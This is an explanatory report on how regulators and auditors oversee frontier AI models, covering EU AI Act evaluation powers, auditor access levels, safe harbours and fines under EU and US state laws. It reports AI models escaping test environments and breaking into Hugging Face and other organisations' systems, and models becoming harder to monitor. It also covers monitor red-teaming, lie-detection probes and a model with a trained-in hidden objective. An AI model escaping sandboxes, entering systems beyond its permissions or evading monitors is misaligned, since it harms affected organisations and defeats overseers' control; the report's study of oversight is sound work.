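A developer's documents about its model may not match how the model behaves. The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the documents leave questions open, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, warns of a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for inspecting a model. The Commission published a draft in March and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land (2026). It adopted the regulation on 20 July. The rules became binding law when the regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

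The Commission can also ask to use the model through an interface, read its source code, examine its weights and enter the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The developer must not slow the evaluators down with technical limits, and the Commission can specify a minimum speed. An evaluator limited to ten prompts a minute, for example, would need more than two months to try a million.

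The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

The developer has some protection. The Commission must issue a formal decision that specifies the access it wants, the technical means and the deadline. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts. The developer can also object that an outside expert appointed by the Commission is not independent or qualified, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on these grounds only if the developer's evidence is "manifestly and unequivocally" convincing.

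### From a finding to a recall

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures "requests" too, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

Christoph explains that the two sides can also settle: a developer may offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make them legally binding and take no further action. This procedure, which is similar to one in EU competition law, could be a useful way to make voluntary promises enforceable. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments, or if the Commission closed the case on the basis of false or incomplete information.

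The Commission must normally let the developer comment before ordering a measure. Article 94 of the AI Act applies this rule from general EU product law, which gives companies at least ten working days to comment unless the matter is urgent.

The Commission must follow a longer procedure to impose a fine. It opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. The Commission can extend the deadline, but three weeks is a short time to answer a case that could end in a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, the maximum for a large company according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

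The developer can also see the evidence, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with others' business secrets redacted. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for officials' internal documents. They may not show the secret parts to the developer. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission.

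If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose one. Each information request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A developer therefore gains little by answering slowly and hoping the deadline will pass.

Even before opening proceedings, the European Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, on a first look, the developer seems to have broken the law. The European system is therefore faster in a crisis than its many procedural steps suggest.

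None of this would help much with a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download. The developer could stop offering it, but thousands of people might already have copies, and a recall order to the developer would not apply to them. The Commission would have to find the danger in such models before release.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that the requests went to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also received questions about their duties to assess and limit that risk. These are the most advanced models, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) describes as those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

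Public accounts differ on how many companies received which questions. Two days after the Commission sent the requests, a spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). But on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that these requests covered three topics, which Virkkunen summarised five days later as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. One of the questions was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

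More than 30 companies is a lot if the questions covered only the most advanced models. The most likely explanation is that most of the companies got general questions about their documentation and training, and only the leading developers had to answer detailed questions about security. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, so the total is poor evidence that it is closely examining 30 companies.

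The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews reporting.

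The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but the press reports about the October requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

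A Commission spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. Opening proceedings would bring the Commission closer to imposing a fine but would not give it any new way to investigate, because it can already demand information and access to models.

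The case shows why the power to compel answers is useful. Two companies had disclosed their own accidents and presumably wanted to look cooperative, but they did not volunteer enough to satisfy the regulator. It is not yet public whether they revealed more once they had to answer.

### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act generally exempts research and testing that a developer does before it releases a model. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. The exemption could also limit what the Commission may ask. An Article 91 request has to be for checking compliance, so a developer that had no legal duty during a test could argue that the AI Office has no authority to ask about it.

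People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could nevertheless treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and it would be odd if their assessments could omit the most alarming thing they had learned. This argument is stronger for a model that was on sale in Europe, whether at the time or later, than for one that was never released.

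The Commission seems to have a strong legal basis for asking what an escape reveals about a model that Europeans can use, but a weaker one for punishing the escape itself. It may have no authority over a purely internal model, which is a serious gap if developers keep their most capable models for their own use. The *FRONTIER Act* in the US Congress would address this gap more directly by letting officials suspend a model's internal use.

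The Act also gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This gap is less worrying because it is temporary and the leading developers have since replaced their best models.

### Too few people to read the answers

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Virkkunen gave the European Parliament a similar figure of more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the office. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That expertise is relevant because the year's main incidents were break-ins. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports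 the Commission's work.

But with 40 people, the unit would have little more than one person per company if more than 30 companies sent full answers, and the same people would also have to run evaluations, prepare cases and keep up with new models. The AI policy non-profit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is about four times the present number. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its estimate may be high, but even half of it would mean doubling the unit.

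In September the New York Times found that limited staff and funding had hampered enforcement of the EU AI Act (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to examine the most advanced models. The rules on independence may shrink this group further. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. People who know how to test leading models often learned by working for the companies that build them. Such a contract does not automatically rule an expert out, so the Commission may sometimes have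 to choose between an evaluator with more experience and one with fewer ties.

It can find help by keeping a standing list of approved experts and by appointing members of the Scientific Panel without advertising the job. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including tests of AI agents. These arrangements are sensible, but they were still being set up when the first answers arrived.

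### What a model test cannot show

Even a well-staffed regulator could check some claims much more easily than others. If a developer reports that its model refuses to help with hacking, an evaluator can try to make it help. With access to the weights, the evaluator can also find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards. But testing the model won't reveal how many break-ins the company has had, when managers learned of them, or whether somebody ignored a warning. That evidence is in logs, internal messages and people's memories.

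The AI Office depends on companies for much of what it can find out about them. An open letter from Pour Demain, two other policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, the letter asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about test results and computing power. It also urged the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

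The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps only if somebody notices that an answer is misleading or incomplete. Boeing's regulator failed to notice this with the 737 MAX. A regulator can partly address the problem by asking several developers the same question and looking closely at any answer that differs from the rest. It can also partly address it by comparing a company's answers with what its employees report, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

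The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commission, two powers that would help a regulator investigate an AI company. The commission can make a company pay for a report by an expert the commission has approved. It can also summon people for interviews, including current and former employees, and lying in such an interview can be a crime. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act contain no comparable power to question witnesses.

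An interview can reveal what a written reply prepared by lawyers leaves out, because the investigator can ask follow-up questions immediately. The report power also means the regulator doesn't have to employ every specialist itself. But the Information Commission enforces data protection law. It could examine whether a developer had used personal data lawfully to train a model, but it would have no obvious basis for asking whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The EU therefore has a wider remit over AI, though Britain has better tools for questioning people.

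### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Access to a model's weights is more dangerous than access to most company files. A developer may spend billions of dollars training a model, but a thief who copies the weights can run it without paying for the training and can remove its safeguards. Every additional person or computer with access adds to the risk of theft, and a government office that held several companies' weights would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Source code and test records are sensitive too, because a competitor could learn from them how the developer trains its models, and a criminal could learn the models' weaknesses.

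The European rules protect developers' information mostly through duties of secrecy. The European Commission must assess outside experts' security before appointing them, and it can dismiss an expert whose security becomes inadequate. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security throughout their appointment. Developers send their documents through EU SEND, a platform that the Commission describes as protecting confidentiality. They can mark business secrets, though they may have to justify each one. If the Commission disagrees and wants to disclose something, the developer has a week to object. The Commission must then issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

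These safeguards should work reasonably well against careless officials and nosy competitors. They protect less against hackers, who are not bound by a duty of secrecy. Keeping the weights on the developer's own machines would protect better against theft. The regulation does not oblige the Commission to take a copy, and evaluators could work on those machines as long as this did not interfere with a proper test.

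That solution conflicts somewhat with the power to switch off logging. A developer that cannot see what the evaluators are doing may also fail to see one of them, or someone using a stolen password, copying the model. But the Commission may disable logs only as far as the evaluation requires, and a developer can notice an unusual amount of data leaving its servers without reading the test questions. The Commission could let the developer keep monitoring outgoing data while hiding everything the evaluators type. A developer would have good reason to ask for this before the evaluation begins.

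## How much access outside researchers and auditors need

Academics and private auditors lack the AI Office's power to order a developer to give access to its model, so they usually rely on whatever access the company offers. When Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, nearly all known outside audits of leading models were black-box, limited to inputs and outputs. They argued that auditors could learn much more with access to the model's internals and the company's records.

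### What each kind of access can show

An auditor with black-box access can prove that a failure exists by producing it. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the transcript is proof. Failing to get such an answer proves much less, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

Black-box testing also makes it hard to tell the model apart from the filters around it. A refusal may come from a filter that someone who stole the model could leave out. The developer can fix this without revealing any internals, by switching off the filters for the auditor or supplying a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts both options as black-box access.

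Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one, so an auditor who can read the probabilities can see how close the model came to an answer it did not give. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as gray-box access. Here, fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples the auditor chooses. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge often remains in the model. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune can find out what the model would do for someone who had removed its safeguards, which is especially important if the developer lets people download the weights.

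White-box access lets auditors search for prompts that make a model fail instead of guessing at them. The model's gradients show how each small change to an input would move the model towards or away from a failure, and a program can use them to find a prompt that causes one. Auditors can also examine what the model represents internally. For example, to check whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, an auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. Without white-box access, the auditor can only compare the chatbot's replies to the two groups. If no classifier can identify the user's politics, the replies probably don't depend on them. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect, and a classifier may also fail because it is a poor one.

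Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to material outside the model itself: source code, documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors can use this material to decide where to look. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The company's records can also show whether it knew about a problem and what it did next.

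Some auditors think this asks for too much. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, a professional algorithm auditor, argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find the cause. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems that are easy to repair. The post recommends studying how a system has treated real people instead of inventing test inputs.

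This is good advice for a hiring tool that has already screened thousands of applicants. It does not help with an unreleased model, which has no history, or with a harm so rare that it hasn't happened yet. The historical records also have to come from the company or a regulator, so this method needs more than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system with less risk of exposing the developer's secrets.

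### How many trials an auditor needs

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of independent trials. The chance that *n* trials all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs that chance to be no more than 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works for small *p* because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 trials, the exact answer is 2,995 and the approximation gives 3,000.

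By the same rule, an auditor who runs 3,000 trials without a failure can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the model handles 100 million conversations a day, a rate just below that would still mean almost 100,000 failures a day. To get the limit down to 100 a day, the auditor would need three million trials without a failure.

Auditors who pay for their own queries may not be able to afford this. The table assumes that a short question costs one cent and a long task, in which the model works as an agent with software tools, costs $2.

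| Failure rate | Trials needed | Cost with short questions | Cost with agent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 | $600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $30,000 | $6 million |

Somebody also has to check the results. If an expert needs five minutes for each one, checking 3,000 trials takes 250 hours. A university group could therefore measure a chatbot's common failures quite cheaply, but it would need free queries and automatic grading to rule out rare failures of an agent.

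The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Asking one question 3,000 times reveals little about how a model answers other questions. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately, and a model with a hidden trigger phrase could pass millions of ordinary trials. Following the gradients is a better way to look for such weaknesses, but it may miss them.

An auditor who can read a model's output probabilities can skip some of the trials. If the model would begin its answer to a certain prompt with a particular word once in 1,000 attempts, the auditor can see that probability, 0.001, after a single query. But the auditor still has to think of the prompt, and a harmful answer can begin in many different ways.

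### What auditors lack most

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how far one of these three resources can make up for another. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model's internals each probe could access, how many queries it got ("data") and how large the probe was ("compute").

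In the first experiment, the probes estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because an auditor can measure the gap by collecting more of the model's outputs.

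In the second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by how often it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they had. Adding the raw scores behind the predictions and all the hidden layers raised the average to about 0.7.

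This result weakens one argument for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the audits' findings as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the developer passes on the real system's answers. An auditor who suspects cheating needs to see inside the model or confirm in some other way that it is the one customers use.

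The third experiment tested how well probes could spot lies, using four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the hidden layers scored 0.90. A probe with access to the hidden layer closest to the output scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. On average, each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A developer that refused to reveal the whole model could therefore have given an auditor most of the benefit by revealing just that layer.

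The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie two of the models' probes did no better than chance. More training data often lowered scores on unseen kinds of lies slightly, perhaps because the probes became too specialised. Auditors do not know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a lie detector could work for them now.

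Goyal and colleagues conclude that what auditors need most depends on the type of audit. Fairness audits need queries and computing power, while audits for manipulation or lies need access to the model's internals. They recommend that rules specify a combination of resources for each type of audit. The general approach is convincing, but it's too early to write their numbers into a regulation. Two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers with five input features, and the benefit of access varied a lot even among the four language models. The experiments measured computing power by the size of the probe, so they don't show whether an auditor could afford to run millions of agent tasks. The experiments also left out documents, training data and interviews.

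Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier contest that did include training data. A team with the data and the model's weights discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into the model, but a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both, the contest cannot show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

### Auditing the whole company

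*Frontier AI Auditing* has the most detailed plan for combining these kinds of access. The audits it proposes would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

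The proposal's main demand is that auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can still mislead readers about its developer. Auditors might test the public chatbot thoroughly while employees use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. The company might protect its product well but guard the model's weights poorly, or loosen a filter a week after the audit ends. Auditors would therefore look at how the company makes decisions and what it uses its computers for, since unexplained computing time could reveal a training run that the company hadn't mentioned.

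Few audits could examine all of this in depth, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much readers can rely on the result.

| Level | Access and time | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents; weeks to a few months | The auditors found no glaring problems in that system | Dangerous abilities that are hard to bring out; anything the company hid | $300,000 to $600,000 |
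| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, extensive documents, staff interviews; months | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own release rules, in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything; years | The company has very probably not hidden a major training run or safety gap | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
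| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections; continuous | The company is complying even if it has tried to cheat | Unknown ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all developers of leading models, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible with the methods of early 2026. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, so a company could pass while concealing a second, more dangerous model. Readers could at least learn of that risk from the AAL-1 label, but not from the word "audited" alone.

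Finding enough qualified auditors, and persuading companies to let them in, would probably be harder than paying for audits, though the cost estimates are very uncertain. An audit costing $1 million a year would add 0.3 percent to the spending of a developer that only just met the *FRONTIER Act*'s spending test of $1 billion over three years.

To discourage companies from withholding information, the proposal borrows a rule from financial auditing. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion rather than leave the question open. Conclusions would also expire once the company changed something they depended on, such as the model or its filters.

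### Access by invitation

Developers sometimes give outsiders access voluntarily, and this can be productive. Researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff, and found several new vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

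But a company that invites outside researchers in also decides how much access they get. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, three METR researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had seven questions agreed in advance and were originally given two days at OpenAI's offices. When that proved too short, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for withholding the model, but outsiders cannot judge whether it did.

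Outside evaluators often have little time, even for routine tests. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, had about a week. Evaluators with three weeks or less can look for obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. If the period is longer, the developer may keep changing the model, and evaluators may end up testing a version that nobody will use.

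Casper and colleagues think developers will keep access narrow unless the law requires more, since a thorough audit could expose weak products or careless management and lead to lawsuits. They note that Google, lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, told the EU there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code. The current rules give independent researchers no right to look inside a model.

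### A right to data under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives European researchers a right to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can obtain this data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children's health.

A researcher first applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose who funds the work, explain why the project needs the requested data, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision.

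If the coordinator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator, a public authority, then has 15 days to decide.

Article 40 has a lighter procedure for data that anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers, including those from non-profit groups, can ask the platform for it directly. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission imposed the first penalty under the act, fining X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million for three breaches, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. One was X's failure to give researchers access to public data.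 The other two concerned its paid "verified" badges and its archive of advertisements.

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission found researchers could no longer collect public data from X independently, and that X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles. X had 90 working days to fix these problems. The case suggests that a legal right to data, even public data, can be of little use for a long time if the company makes it hard to exercise.

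A similar right for AI would have to cover more. Platform researchers mostly want records of what users saw and did, but AI researchers would also need large numbers of free queries, versions of the model without filters, and sometimes access to its internals. Article 40's procedure would suit these requests quite well, because a coordinator could demand stronger security from an applicant who wanted more dangerous access. But it would be too slow for a test that had to finish before a model's release, because objections and decisions would add 30 days to the time needed to approve the application.

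### Protecting people who test in good faith

Researchers can test a public product without an invitation, but they may break its terms of service, because many safety tests involve trying to make a model do something its developer forbids. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in a serious dispute, threaten to sue under contract or anti-hacking law. The risk may be small for a well-known university with its own lawyers, but it might deter a graduate student from publishing.

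A safe harbour would remove much of that risk. The developer or the legislature would promise that researchers who followed certain rules would not be sued or lose their accounts. The rules might require them to report a flaw privately first, to avoid other people's data and to stop once they had shown that the flaw exists. A company can withdraw its own promise, so a safe harbour in law would be more dependable. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limited safe harbours that cover only researchers who follow established good practice and do not leave a "liability gap". A researcher who carelessly published a working recipe for a weapon, for instance, should still be liable for the harm.

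One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. This objection is fairly weak for tests of a public product, because the safe harbour gives criminals no new tools and someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to worry about terms of service. The developer needs to block suspicious accounts quickly, but it could still do so if researchers registered beforehand or could appeal. The objection is much stronger when researchers get special access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a model without refusal training to help with an attack. It makes sense to vet people before giving them that kind of access, as Article 40 does for internal platform data.

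Even ordinary queries can expose private data, because researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat personal information from its training data. Records of users' conversations are even more sensitive. But an auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could run a program on the company's servers and take away only the totals, without reading anyone's conversations.

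Companies also worry about their secrets. The probabilities a model gives to words can reveal details of its size and design, and an auditor who works for several developers may carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. They suggest letting auditors develop tests on a mock version of the model and submit them to run on the real one, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. For deeper access, auditors could work at the company's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites.

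None of these methods is completely safe. An auditor who never receives the weights may still be able to reconstruct some of them from other internal information, so a developer will occasionally have good grounds for refusing a request. Casper and colleagues propose having someone settle such disputes. That person should come from outside the company, because the company could otherwise call any inconvenient request a security risk.

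## Whether fines and orders change what companies do

Finding a breach improves safety only if companies expect to lose by committing one. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a gamble. On his account, a fine deters when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the offender, *F* is the fine and *G* is the offender's gain. Dividing the gain by the fine therefore gives the detection rate that the fine needs.

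Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion can gain $200 million by skipping a safety step, perhaps because it can release its model before a rival.

| Penalty | Total fine | Detection rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 percent of turnover | $600 million | Above 33 percent |
| Fixed maximum of $1 million | $1 million | 20,000 percent, which is impossible |
| $250,000 a day for 60 days | $15 million | 1,333 percent, which is impossible |

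The largest fine deters the developer if it expects to be punished more than one time in three. The other two, $1 million and $15 million, cannot deter it even if detection is certain, because it would still keep $199 million or $185 million of its $200 million gain. The daily fine would have to run for more than 800 days to cancel the gain.

A one-in-three chance of punishment is hard to reach because the regulator has to notice the breach, prove it and win any appeal. If it notices half of all breaches, proves three-quarters of those and wins four-fifths of the appeals, it punishes only 30 percent, and the developer still gains by skipping the step. The regulator may also impose less than the maximum fine. At half the maximum, the developer would have to expect a two-in-three chance of punishment to be deterred.

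Small fines can still enforce duties that cost little to meet. If a safety report costs $300,000 to prepare, a $1 million fine deters a company from skipping it as long as the chance of being caught is above 30 percent. Skipping it is easy to detect, because anyone can see that the report is missing from the company's website.

Becker's condition leaves out the bad publicity and investor lawsuits that a fine can bring, which may make it hurt more than its amount suggests. But a manager who expects to leave before the regulator acts may ignore even a large fine.

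### The penalties AI developers face

The European Union has the largest fines. The AI Act's text as of July 2026 sets a maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. A developer that had raised billions from investors but sold very little could be fined at most €15 million.

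The Commission must find that a developer acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. Christoph reports a lower maximum, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for obstructing an investigation, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for every offence. The lower figure matches the one in a different article of the Act, on misleading answers to national authorities.

A lower cap on fines for withholding evidence would have been a serious weakness, because the developer in the example could have refused to hand over proof of a $600 million offence and paid at most $200 million.

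The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets a fine, and any commitments the developer has made. Article 101 does not mention the developer's gain or its chance of escaping detection, the two main factors in Becker's condition. It does require fines to be "dissuasive", so the Commission could reasonably take both into account. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the article.

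Fines under the US state laws are much smaller.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and serious incidents | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | In force since January 2026; no publicly known penalty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
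| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | Attorney general; the state emergency agency imposes the daily penalty | Disclosure statements due from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, according to the penalty section in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already filed a complaint under the law.

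New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The final version gives the state more room to adapt than California has, because a new office can write rules without returning to the legislature, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both states reduced their fines tenfold. California's legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before they passed SB 53, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York made the same cut for first violations, and a repeat offender there will risk at most $3 million instead of $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The reduction hardly matters for the developer in the example, since $10 million would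 not have deterred it either. But it matters for cheaper precautions. A $10 million fine could deter a company from skipping a safeguard costing $5 million if the state caught more than half of offenders, whereas a $1 million fine could not, even if the state caught all of them.

The total could be higher if a court found many violations. Neither the California nor the Illinois penalty section explains how to count them, such as whether each day or model is a separate violation. Canceling a gain of $200 million would take 200 violations in California or 68 in Illinois, each fined at the maximum.

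Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has other gaps. Its million-dollar fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that trains a very powerful model and publishes nothing about it would not face them. The law also forbids large developers to operate a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue could easily pay.

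Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Under the Illinois definition, a stolen or escaped model generally counts only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, so a developer would probably have to report a similar break-in only if its model had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. California also limited some of its incident categories to cases of actual harm before passing SB 53. These narrow definitions may keep an attorney general from learning of a problem in time to prevent injuries.

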